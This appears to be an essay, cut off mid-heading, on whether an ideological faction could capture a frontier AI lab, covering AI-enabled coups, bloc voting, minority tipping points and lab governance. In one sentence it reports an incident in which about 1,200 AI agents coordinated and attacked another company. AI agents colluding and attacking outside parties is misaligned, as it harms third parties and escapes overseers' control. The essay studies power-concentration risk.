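# Could a committed ideological faction capture an advanced AI project?

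## What capturing an AI project would mean, and why ideology is thought to matter

A frontier AI project is a company or government programme that trains AI systems at or near the best current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each run one. The question of whether a small group with strong shared beliefs could take over such a project draws on the history of revolutions, in which disciplined minorities have several times taken a state from a larger, less organised majority. It also draws on newer research into what one person, or a handful of people, could do with AI systems that outperform human experts.

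Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to obey, officials to carry out instructions and workers to turn up, and any of these people can refuse. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, whoever commanded those systems would need few human supporters, perhaps none. An AI-enabled coup, in this sense, is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on advanced AI in place of human supporters.

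The arithmetic behind the worry is crude. Davidson and colleagues take an estimate that the largest AI company will have about 10²³ computer operations per second by 2030, and divide it by estimates of what a human brain performs, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The result is between one million and ten billion artificial workers, if AI gets as much out of each operation as a brain does. The range spans a factor of ten thousand, so no single figure in it is very reliable, but even the low end is a large staff for one person to command. Davidson and colleagues also say that the danger depends on capabilities far beyond those of the systems they knew in April 2025.

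### How developers build a frontier model, and where control lies

Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, they run an enormous computation over trillions of words of text, which adjusts the numbers inside the model until it predicts text well. Anyone who has these numbers, called the model weights, can run the model or alter it. In post-training, the developers shape how the model behaves. Human raters may score its answers, and the developers may also train it to follow written principles. Many developers set out those principles in a model spec, which describes how the model should behave and whose instructions it should put first. Some, including Anthropic, call this document a constitution. Finally, in deployment, the company decides who may use the model and with which safeguards.

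Control over the project therefore sits in four places, and a group could hold one without the others.

Computing power comes first because an AI project can't train or run models without it. Senior figures decide which teams get the chips. With more chips, a team can run more copies of a model, and it can also get better answers from the same model. For example, o1, an early OpenAI system that reasons at length before it answers, improved from about 20 to about 80 per cent on a mathematics competition when it had more computing power for each problem.

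Someone who holds a model's weights and has enough computers can train the safeguards out. Developers already keep versions for research that lack most of the safeguards. OpenAI has described such models as trained not to refuse requests, even those that would lead to unsafe answers.

The model spec matters most when instructions conflict. Davidson and colleagues sketch a company that builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management argues that these would slow the work down, and overrules them. Nobody involved is plotting anything, but the company now has an AI workforce that will do unethical things on request, and some of those things could later help someone seize power. If the developers went further and designed the system to obey one leader or small group above all others, the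 AI workforce would have a singular loyalty. A singular loyalty is open, whereas a secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve the interests of one person or group.

Deployment decisions determine who can use what the project builds. A project can run a model internally for months before releasing it, and can withhold the strongest version indefinitely.

Anyone with authorised access to these systems, from engineer to chief executive, is an insider. Insiders may not get the result they want, because control over a model's values is still imprecise. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay by David Althaus and co-authors, reports that in the first days after Grok 3's release, engineers at xAI had trouble stopping the model from naming Elon Musk, the company's founder, when users asked who spreads the most disinformation. The essay suggests that the model may have picked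 this up in pre-training. By contrast, models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek censor topics in line with Communist Party propaganda. A group that took over a model spec would probably get much of what it wanted, along with some results it didn't expect.

### What counts as capture

An ideological faction is an organised group, inside or around an institution, that acts together to advance a shared doctrine. "Ideological" describes how strongly people hold a belief and how they organise around it, whatever their politics. Safety advocates who want to slow AI development could form a faction, as could accelerationists who want to speed it up or nationalists who want their country to win. A ruling party can act as one inside a state programme. People who share a belief but do not coordinate are not a faction, even if they make up half a company. Members of a decision-making body, such as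 a board, form a bloc when they always vote or act together.

Capture means gaining lasting control over what a project builds, whom its AI obeys, or what values the AI is trained on, against the project's stated purpose.

Capturing an AI project means taking control of it, which distinguishes capture from influence, theft and coups. If employees sign an open letter and the company delays a product by three months, they have influenced the project, but the same people still make the decisions. If a spy copies the weights and takes them abroad, the theft may be a catastrophe, but the same people still control the original project and train its next model as they intended. A coup aims to take control of the state. A faction could capture an AI company only to decide what values the world's most popular AI system holds, and never attempt a coup. A president could also stage a coup with AI that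 the military had bought properly, without any change of control at the company that made it.

The phrase "against the project's stated purpose" can be hard to apply. Founders who pursue the mission they wrote down have not captured the project, however fervently they believe in it. But some missions are vague enough that two opposed camps can each claim to be following them, and a board may have the legal power to rewrite the mission. In such cases, better evidence of capture is whether the group hid what it was doing and whether anyone outside it could still reverse the result.

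### Strong conviction and fanaticism

Most factions are not fanatical. Althaus and his co-authors reserve "ideological fanaticism" for a combination of three things:

- dogmatic certainty, both about facts and about morals, usually resting on an authority that cannot err, such as a scripture, a leader or a party;
- hatred of an out-group, within a picture of the world that divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them";
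- readiness to use any means, including brutal violence.

Each element comes in degrees, and the most dangerous form needs high levels of all three. Their example of a partial case is a "Bayesian Nazi", who holds the hateful views only as probabilities and so could abandon them in light of evidence. Someone without the hatred would lack the motive for mass harm, and someone who felt it but wasn't ready to use violence wouldn't act on it.

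Martin Luther King Jr. shows how strong moral conviction differs from fanaticism. His views were radical for his time, and he made great personal sacrifices for them. But he remained open to evidence, sought allies across racial lines and explicitly opposed violence, so he meets none of the three criteria for fanaticism. The same test has to apply to people who work on AI. Calling a living person or group fanatical requires evidence for all three criteria, and a fervent manifesto about the future of AI will seldom provide evidence for more than the first.

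The essay also contrasts fanaticism with malevolent personality, meaning high levels of narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy or sadism. Malevolent people generally act in their own interest, while many fanatics will sacrifice themselves, even die, for the cause. Plenty of fanatics have none of these traits and commit atrocities out of sincere conviction, and a malevolent person such as the serial killer Ted Bundy can have no ideology to speak of. But the leaders of fanatical movements, such as Stalin, Hitler, Mao and Pol Pot, almost always showed these traits to a high degree. The difference matters in practice for an AI project because a malevolent chief executive is one person to watch, whereas a faction is several people who cover for one another, and it can outlast the departure of any one of them.

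Althaus and his co-authors cite history to explain why ideology deserves particular attention when greed and ambition also drive people to seize things. By their count, fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. They did the classifying themselves, say that they are not historians, and concede that several judgement calls are debatable. They attribute the other two, King Leopold's rule in the Congo and the First World War, mainly to greed and to rivalry between states respectively, so harm on this scale has not always required an ideology.

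In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a doctoral student in sociology raised a different objection to the definition, arguing that danger also comes from mainstream worldviews whose holders regard them as neutral, rational and benevolent. The student's example was the killing of between 500,000 and one million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers that professed liberal democratic values. A co-author replied that fanatical anti-communism had largely driven the killings, and that liberal states had betrayed their own principles by backing them. Another commenter asked whether this was a "no true Scotsman" defence, which attributes every crime by one's own side to some other ideology.

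The author answered that liberal states have courts, elections and a free press that expose and correct such crimes, while single-party regimes remove those checks by design. That is a fair defence of liberal institutions, but it does less to support the definition, which is hard to test if people apply the label only after the atrocity. The student's point also applies rather well to AI companies, where a doctrine that most of the staff take for common sense would meet little resistance, and nobody would have to hate anyone. This is a good reason to ask about factions in general and to keep fanaticism as a narrower term for the worst case.

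### The argument, step by step

Put together, the history and the AI research yield an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. Committed minorities have seized states from larger, looser majorities.
2. They did so through cohesion, patience and few scruples.
3. Frontier AI projects are small, secretive and centrally controlled.
4. Therefore a cohesive, patient and unscrupulous group has an advantage in capturing one.

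The Bolsheviks are the standard illustration of the first two premises. They began in 1903 as Lenin's faction of a Russian socialist party and waited fourteen years for a chance to take power. In the autumn of 1917 they won majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets, the elected councils of workers and soldiers, and in early November they overthrew the Provisional Government. In the Constituent Assembly election later that month, they received 23.3 per cent of the vote and 183 of the 767 seats. The Socialist Revolutionaries, a broader and looser party with its strength among the peasants, received 37.6 per cent and 324 seats. The Bolsheviks dispersed the assembly in January 1918, and from 1921 theirs was the only legal party. They were a minority nationally, but more than ten million people had voted for them, and until 1918 they governed with a breakaway wing of the Socialist Revolutionaries.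 They were also strong in Petrograd and Moscow, the two cities where a group could seize the government.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about history. The first is true, but it establishes only that such seizures can happen. We can't infer how often they succeed from a list of winners, and the committed groups that failed are mostly forgotten. The second premise has the same weakness, since many of the losers were cohesive too. Althaus and his co-authors do give reasons for thinking that the traits help. People who are certain of their cause will take risks that others refuse, loyalty makes coordination easier, and a group that is willing to lie and use terror has options that its opponents have ruled out. They are less sure about patience. Mao spent decades building up his power, but they note that he and Hitler were often impatient. They also hold that fanaticism has serious drawbacks, including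 bad judgement and a shortage of allies.

Premise 3 is a claim about AI companies and government programmes, so Russian history cannot support it. It needs evidence about who sits on the boards, who can access the weights, how many people would have to agree to a change in the model spec, and who would notice such a change. Much of what Davidson and colleagues offer on this point is forecast. They expect access to the strongest models to narrow as those models become more dangerous, and expect AI to replace many of the researchers who now need access for their work. They report that in 2025 employees could still use models with few safeguards, and that the public received restricted versions some months later.

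The premises support the conclusion less strongly than they seem to. Secrecy and central control favour whoever is already at the centre, and would help a chief executive with no doctrine just as much. For a faction of engineers lower down, they may be the main obstacle. The argument is also in tension with the worry that prompted it. A committed faction has devoted supporters that its rivals lack, but those supporters lose much of their value if AI can replace them, because an AI workforce would also be loyal to a cynic. The faction's advantage would then lie mostly in the earlier stage, when it still has to win over, outvote or outlast the people who make the decisions.

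Althaus and his co-authors concede something similar. They write that AI might make it possible to seize power by manipulation and with little bloodshed, which would widen the pool of people willing to try. Overall, they think fanatics and malevolent actors might be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup. Their case for worrying about fanatics in particular rests far more on what fanatics would do after taking power.

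Davidson and colleagues list furthering an ideology as one of several possible motives for seizing power, along with personal aggrandisement and the belief that not seizing power would lead to something unacceptable, such as a global catastrophe. They make no claim about how common people with such motives are, but argue that the threat deserves precautions anyway. In the scenarios they find most plausible, the person starts out wanting much less power. They worry most about leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, who already hold powerful positions. A faction that starts without such a position has to gain one, or find a decision-making body small enough for its few votes to determine the outcome.

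## How a united minority can prevail in a small group

Suppose a company's board has nine members, and three of them have agreed to vote the same way on everything. The other six decide independently, and on a close question each is as likely to vote yes as no. The bloc needs only two of their votes for a majority, and it will usually get them.

Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, set out the mathematics of how a united minority can prevail in a 1946 article, "The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting". Uzunova (2021), in *Penrose and the Indifferent Crowd*, argues that his real interest went far beyond voting, to the acute social problems of the Cold War. People now remember him mainly for his work on voting. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, a review of the field, lists the benefits of bloc voting among the things researchers try to understand.

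### The arithmetic of a bloc

Let N be the number of members, with N odd so that no vote can tie, and let k be the size of the bloc. A majority is (N + 1)/2 votes. The bloc already has k of them, so it needs at least m = (N + 1)/2 − k more from the N − k members outside it. If each outsider votes like a fair coin, independently of the others, every pattern of their votes is equally likely. There are 2^(N − k) patterns, and the bloc's chance of winning is the fraction of them with enough votes on its side:

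P(bloc wins) = [C(N − k, m) + C(N − k, m + 1) + … + C(N − k, N − k)] / 2^(N − k)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n. On the nine-member board, the six outsiders can vote in 64 patterns. The bloc loses only if none of them agrees with it (one pattern) or exactly one does (six patterns). It wins in the other 57, or 89 per cent of the time. A single director with no allies would be on the winning side 64 per cent of the time by chance.

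In seven of the 57 wins, five or six outsiders already agree, so the motion would pass whatever the bloc did. Penrose's measure of power counts only the other 50 wins, in which the bloc's votes decide the outcome. These make up 78 per cent of the 64 cases.

In an assembly of 1,001, the same three people need 498 of the other 998 votes, barely less than half, and they win about 54 per cent of the time. Their three votes make little difference because the random swings are much larger. When n people vote by tossing coins, the gap between the two sides is typically around the square root of n. That is about 2.4 votes for six people, which a bloc of three can usually outweigh, but about 32 votes for 998 people.

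### A third of a small body and a third of a large one

It is tempting to conclude that small bodies are easier for minorities to dominate. That is true if the minority is a fixed number of people, and false if it is a fixed share. Here is a bloc of one third in bodies of different sizes, with everyone else still tossing coins:

| Bloc | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 75% |
| 3 of 9 | 89% |
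| 7 of 21 | 97% |
| 33 of 99 | over 99.99% |

If a bloc holds a fixed share of the seats, its size grows in proportion to the body, while the random swing among the other members grows only with the square root of the body's size. In a large enough body, the swing therefore almost never overcomes the bloc. In a more general version of the formula, the chance that a bloc of k members wins in a body of N is roughly the probability that a standard normal (bell-curve) variable falls below k/√(N − k), and for a fixed share that ratio rises with √N.

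In the assembly of 1,001, a bloc needs about 38 people, under 4 per cent of the members, to win 89 per cent of the votes held. On the board, the same success rate takes a third of the seats, but that is only three people. Somebody has to find the bloc's members, persuade them, keep them in line and stop all of them from talking, which is easier with three people than with 38. A small body therefore makes a bloc easier to assemble, but it doesn't make a given share of the votes any stronger. A faction that can muster only a handful of people would do better in a small body, while one that already has a third of a company's staff would do better if the whole staff voted.

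A smaller group can also control a bloc from within. If the three directors settle their common position by majority, two of them can decide how all three vote.

### When the others stop tossing coins

All of this depends on the outsiders being undecided and acting separately. Suppose some of the six other directors realise what is going on and vote against the bloc every time, while the rest carry on as before:

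| Outsiders firmly opposed | Outsiders still undecided | Bloc of three wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 89% |
| 1 | 5 | 81% |
| 2 | 4 | 69% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 25% |
| 5 or 6 | 1 or 0 | 0% |

An opposing bloc of equal size cancels out the first, and five opponents leave it with no influence. The other six members don't have to be hostile to the bloc to have this effect. If they meet beforehand, agree on a position and vote together, the bloc's three votes can't change the result. A united majority beats a united minority, as most of OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 when they turned against the board that had dismissed the chief executive.

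When other members become less likely to support a bloc, its chance of winning can fall further in a large body than in a small one. A bloc of one third (334 of 1,001) needs the votes of a quarter of the other members to win. If each of them has a 30 per cent chance of siding with it, the bloc wins more than 99 times in 100. If that chance drops to 20 per cent, it wins less than once in 100. On the nine-member board, the same drop reduces the bloc's chance of winning from 58 per cent to 34 per cent. A large body therefore favours the bloc only while its cause has reasonable support or the other members don't care much about it.

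The bloc's odds also depend on the voting rule. If the board needs six of nine votes to act, the bloc's own motions pass 66 per cent of the time instead of 89. But the bloc can now block anyone else's motion unless all six outsiders support it, which would happen once in 64 votes if they voted by coin toss. A higher threshold therefore makes it harder for a minority to take control but easier for it to prevent change. Similarly, a rule that two people must approve a change gives each of them a veto. Whether such rules protect a project depends on whether the faction wants to change the rules or to stop other people from changing them.

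A bloc can go unnoticed because directors agree with one another on most business. Its members vote the same way as everyone else when the board is unanimous, and their coordination shows only on the few votes that matter. If directors voted by coin flip instead, the others would notice a bloc quickly, because three particular directors would agree on ten votes in a row only about once in a million times.

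### How a like-minded team can form by chance

A faction's members have to be in the same team or on the same committee before they can vote together. Sometimes this happens by chance. Suppose 5 per cent of candidates hold some strong view, and a company fills its teams of five at random. Three or more believers make a majority. The chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113 per cent. Including the chances of four and five brings the total to about 0.12 per cent, or roughly one team in 860.

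The probability that any one such team has no majority of believers is 0.9988. In a company with 200 such teams, the probability that none has a majority of believers is 0.9988^200, or about 79 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is about 21 per cent. Even without a plot, a view held by one employee in twenty therefore has a fair chance of dominating at least one team.

In most companies, employees recommend their friends, managers hire people they studied or worked with, and people apply to teams whose work fits their beliefs. This groups like-minded people together, so random assignment is the wrong model. The grouping has a large effect even if the company hires no more believers. Suppose that, among the same 1,000 employees and 50 believers, 20 of the 200 teams recruit through a network in which 30 per cent hold the view. These teams then contain 30 of the believers, and the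 other 20 are scattered across the remaining 180 teams. The chance that believers have a majority in at least one team rises from 21 per cent to about 97 per cent.

If referrals also raise the overall share of believers, a team with a believer majority becomes even more likely. A majority on a five-person team requires three believers, so doubling their share from 5 to 10 per cent makes a majority on any given team more than seven times as likely. The chance that at least one of 200 teams has such a majority rises to 82 per cent.

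A bloc can also prevail without a majority. Two believers who vote together in a team of five will win seven times in eight if the other three vote at random. With random hiring, about 2.3 per cent of teams contain two or more believers, so a company with 200 teams should expect to have four or five such teams.

The 21 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it is the chance that *some* team has a majority, and most teams can't do much harm. If only five of the 200 teams control anything a faction would want, the chance that it gains a majority on at least one of them through random hiring is about 0.6 per cent. Managers can also overrule a team's vote, if the team votes at all. Deliberate placement is a far more efficient way to capture a particular team, since three people who ask to transfer to it need only a manager's approval.

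### Tipping points in simulations and experiments

The voting formula treats opinions as fixed during a vote. Over months, people also change their habits to fit in with colleagues, and a persistent minority might shift what everyone regards as normal. Researchers have studied this using simulations, paid volunteers and, lately, groups of AI models. Their estimates of the minority size needed range from about 2 per cent to about 67 per cent.

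The best-known low estimate of how large a minority must be to prevail, 10 per cent, comes from a simulation in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011). Each simulated person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. Everyone starts with B except a committed group, who hold A and never change. At each step, a random speaker voices one of their opinions to a random listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both keep only that one. Otherwise, the listener adds it to what they already hold.

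The threshold for the committed group in this model is 9.79 per cent of the population. Just below it, about 65 per cent of the population still hold only B once opinions settle, while just above it B disappears. The time needed to convert the population changes just as sharply. Above the threshold, it grows with the logarithm of the population, so a million people take only about twice as long to convert as a thousand. Below the threshold, it grows exponentially with population, so in a large society the committed group would wait practically for ever. The wait is shorter in a small group, so even a minority below the threshold could win eventually, because nobody on the other side is immune to persuasion.

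The result depends heavily on that last assumption. The simulated majority has no committed members of its own, and nothing discourages people from changing their minds. In a ten-person team, 10 per cent is one person, and most teams have had one stubborn member without adopting all of that person's opinions. The Black share of the American population was above 10 per cent throughout the nineteenth century, so I would not rely on the historical parallel Xie and colleagues offer, that the civil-rights movement took off shortly after that share passed 10 per cent. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a primer on such models, gives a range of 10 to 40 per cent for the threshold when individuals differ in how committed they are.

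The 25 per cent figure has better evidence behind it because it comes from an experiment with people. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 participants online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired people at random and showed both partners the same photograph of a face. Each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody knew how large the group was, and participants saw only their own and their partner's choices, yet every group soon settled on a single name.

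The experimenters then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups the confederates made up less than 25 per cent, and all five attempts failed. By the last round, an average of 6 per cent of the ordinary participants were using the new name. In the other five groups the confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, and 72 to 100 per cent of the ordinary participants adopted the new name. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

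One person can matter so much because a small increase in the share of confederates makes others much more likely to switch. Centola and colleagues found that they could predict 80 per cent of choices by assuming that people remember their last 9 to 13 partners and pick the name most likely to pay. An ordinary participant therefore switches when enough recent partners were confederates. If 15 per cent of partners are confederates, a person's last twelve partners include seven or more of them about 0.07 per cent of the time. At 25 per cent, the figure is about 1.4 per cent, twenty times as high. Each person who switches acts for a while like another confederate, which makes the next switch more likely. Below the threshold, people who switch return to the old name before they can win over anyone else.

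The experiment was small, with only ten groups, and Centola and colleagues say that the 25 per cent threshold is not universal. Their results don't match the models that predict 10 per cent, and fit better with earlier studies of women in corporate leadership, which suggested about 30 per cent.

### Committed minorities among AI models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language models instead of people. They tested four models, using populations of 24 copies for three of them and 48 for the fourth. Two copies at a time chose between two letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each copy's memory held only its last few rounds. Once every copy had settled on one letter, the researchers added copies that always played the other.

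The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 per cent, which is a single copy in a population of 48, to 67 per cent, a majority. Much of the difference came from the letters, because each population tended to settle on a particular letter when it started from scratch, and a small group could push it towards that letter much more easily than away from it. In one model, the population abandoned the weaker letter without any committed copies. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found the same imbalance with other words. For one pair, 3 per cent was enough to tip a population in one direction, but tipping it back took more than 63 per cent. They also found that a committed group could sometimes reach a difficult target by first moving the population to an intermediate word, though fewer than one in ten of these two-step routes reduced the total number of committed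 agents required.

A minority's influence depends on its members' positions as well as their number. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated networks of 10,000 agents, using behaviour that earlier researchers had extracted from four language models. In the most uneven network, where a few agents had far more contacts than the rest, the median share of committed agents needed to tip the population was 3 per cent if they held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent if they were placed at random, and 35 per cent if they held the worst-connected positions. Position probably matters in companies too, where a research lead who talks to every team would be worth several engineers who talk to only one to a faction seeking influence.

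Some of these results disappear when the task changes, however. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), agents held opinions by degrees instead of trying to choose the same word. As the committed share rose from 5 to 40 per cent, the majority's average view shifted smoothly, with no tipping point. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight small models revise their confidence in factual claims, and found that the network's connectivity explained almost nothing about where simulated populations ended up. Each model's own drift and the wording of the messages mattered instead. Sharp tipping points seem specific to games that reward players for matching one another.

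None of these results show what people on a board would do. Ashery and colleagues say they don't treat their models as stand-ins for humans, and *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites recent warnings that language models behave inconsistently in social simulations. The results could apply more directly to a project in which AI agents do much of the work, because a few planted agents might shift how the others operate. Passaro and colleagues point to an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI coordinated among themselves and attacked the company Hugging Face. They take it as a sign that groups of this size already exist.

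### How much carries over to an AI company

The volunteers who named photographs had no reason to prefer one name to another, whereas an engineer who thinks a safety test is essential loses something by going along with colleagues who want to drop it. Centola and colleagues accept that emotional attachment to established behaviour would add resistance. When they modelled a bias in favour of the existing convention, the minority needed to be only marginally larger, but that bias was mild, much weaker than a conviction somebody would resign over. In the model in *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (2026), the share of committed people needed to prevail approaches 50 per cent under unfavourable settings, at which point a minority has no special advantage left.

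Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler explain in a VoxEU column, *social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, that historical cases can't settle the matter because researchers can't use data on past norm changes to work out which model would have predicted them. They therefore ran a large laboratory experiment, described in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, in which the group's preferences shifted gradually and strong pressure to conform could hold the old norm in place. This is closer to office life than a naming game is, but the majority's own preferences were changing, which a faction can't count on.

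The tipping experiments also leave out authority, since their committed members had the same power as everyone else and nobody could overrule, reassign or sack them. A minority of engineers might well change what a team treats as normal, such as how carefully people document a risky run. But it can't change a model spec that way if someone who disagrees has to sign off on the change.

Both the voting formula and the tipping experiments favour a minority when the majority is indifferent, so a faction should do best on questions that the others find dull, which can include appointments. Suppose one of the six unaligned directors leaves and the bloc of three proposes a replacement who will vote with it. Eight people vote, and the bloc needs two of the other five. If those five decide by tossing coins, it succeeds 81 per cent of the time and then holds four of the nine seats. If another unaligned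 director leaves, the bloc needs only one of the remaining four to fill that seat too, and succeeds 94 per cent of the time. On these assumptions, a bloc with a third of the board gets an outright majority from two vacancies about three times in four.

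## Who holds control inside frontier AI companies

A board majority is useful to a faction only if nobody can replace the directors, and at most frontier AI companies somebody can. Anthropic is the easiest to examine because it published a registration statement in October 2026, ahead of its initial public offering, and had to explain who elects its directors.

### Who controls the votes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. Another, Class F, consists of a single share that the seven co-founders hold together. That share always carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder questions, including the election of the remaining directors, however many shares others buy.

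Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so four of them can decide any ordinary question, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. They don't need anyone else's agreement, whereas a bloc of three on a nine-member board needs two outsiders to agree with it. Founders can also keep their votes while owning little of the company, since each can sell or give away 98 per cent of the stock they held at listing. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts chief executive Dario Amodei's holding at about 245 million shares, so he could keep his vote with roughly five million.

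Control could be held by fewer people as founders leave. With three left, two could decide how to vote the share. If the group falls below three for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company cancels the share without paying for it, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If the founders can't agree, their share's votes are split in proportion to the other shareholders' votes, so those shareholders decide the outcome.

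That last detail comes from The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of seven drafts of the filing. The first draft had no founder share, and the trust held control. Anthropic added the share in a later draft, so the balance of power in a company can change a good deal before the public sees any document. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders get votes only on limited matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

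Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, so it doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company has put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on that committee. These arrangements don't amount to capture, but they determine how many people a faction would have to persuade, and a group of engineers couldn't win a shareholder vote without those people.

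Less is public about OpenAI, which submitted a draft registration statement to US regulators confidentially in June 2026. Its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control when the commercial business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and Microsoft then held about 27 per cent, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. The other three developers belong to larger companies. Lichtenberg (2026) compares Anthropic's share structure with those used by Zuckerberg and Musk in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. In autumn 2026, litigants in a Delaware court challenged a change to Meta's shares that would preserve Zuckerberg's control.

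| Company | Who can replace its leaders | Founders' voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust, through the directors it elects | Seven founders cast 50.1% of general shareholder votes |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | None disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent, Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold Alphabet shares that carry ten votes apiece |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg holds shares with extra votes |
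| xAI | Its parent, SpaceX | Elon Musk leads SpaceX and holds shares with extra votes |

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At least four in five of the 5,300 joined in those 21 months. A headcount for Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX would be a poor guide to their AI work, because most of their staff do other things. A faction would most want to know the size of the core team that trains a company's largest models, but companies seldom publish it.

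### The decisions a faction would want to make

Executives and senior researchers decide which team gets the chips and what goes into the model spec, without a shareholder vote. Little is public about how they make these decisions.

Some of the computing power comes from outside the companies. Anthropic has about $900 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, and its suppliers include Alphabet and SpaceX, which each own a competitor. thezvi quotes a report that Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion "regardless of actual usage". Suppliers can limit how much computing power Anthropic gets, but its own managers divide it among teams. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have their own large data centres, so a dispute over chips could reach the head of the parent company. None of the five developers appears to have published rules for dividing computing power among its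 teams.

A large training run occupies many chips for weeks, so whoever allocates chips can usually stop one. The best public evidence of who else holds control is in developers' policies on dangerous capabilities, which deal mostly with release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives the final decision to deploy a model to the chief executive or someone he designates, after advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 gave the decision jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, though the company has since rewritten that policy. Google DeepMind's framework of early 2025 refers such questions to internal councils, and Meta's refers them to a leadership team. It is hard to tell from published documents who makes the decision at xAI below Musk.

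OpenAI and Anthropic publish their model specs, so outsiders can see when the text changes. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, led the writing of the constitution that it published in January 2026. One person with a small group of colleagues can therefore shape a document that guides a model with millions of users. Outsiders can't tell from the text who could overrule its writers, or whether the engineers trained the model on exactly those principles.

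Companies have good reason not to disclose who can access their model weights, since a list of names would help a thief. But without that information, outsiders can't easily judge how many people could copy a model or run it without its safeguards. Davidson and colleagues doubt that tighter restrictions on employees' access would constrain chief executives, who could demand unmonitored access on the grounds that monitoring slows them down or creates legal risk. Outsiders can also press a company to remove safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove some in 2026, and when the company refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk.

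In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from public release because it judged the model, which could find and exploit software flaws on its own, too dangerous. It first limited access to its staff and a few customers, then extended it to selected organisations, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems. This may well have been the responsible choice, but it meant that a private company decided which institutions could defend themselves first, and no agreed public rules governed that decision.

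### Why leaders need their staff

Leaders with formal authority still need the cooperation of the people who do the work. If an engineer refuses to remove a safeguard, the leader has to find another who is able and willing to do it. If many employees resign, the company loses skills that take months to replace, and a competitor probably hires the people who left. An employee who goes to a regulator or a journalist can ruin a plan that depends on secrecy, and leaders who expect this may never attempt one.

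In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that a head of state who needs many helpers has to give them a justification they can accept, which limits what the leader can openly do. An ideological faction has an advantage because its doctrine supplies the justification. But it is still limited to acts that the doctrine can be made to justify, and to the number of people who believe it.

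Refusal works best when people know that others will refuse too. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, to explain how a minority of soldiers can carry out a coup. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters sometimes gather the senior commanders and announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence for support. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could succeed this way even if most of the rest privately preferred the old government.

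If the chief executive announces at a company meeting that the research leads all support a change, employees who object may not know how many of their colleagues agree with them. An open letter helps because employees can see how many people have signed, as OpenAI's staff could in 2023. However, a faction of engineers can threaten to resign just as effectively as the staff who want to stop it, and a leader who gives in may be giving in to a minority.

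### How automation could weaken the check

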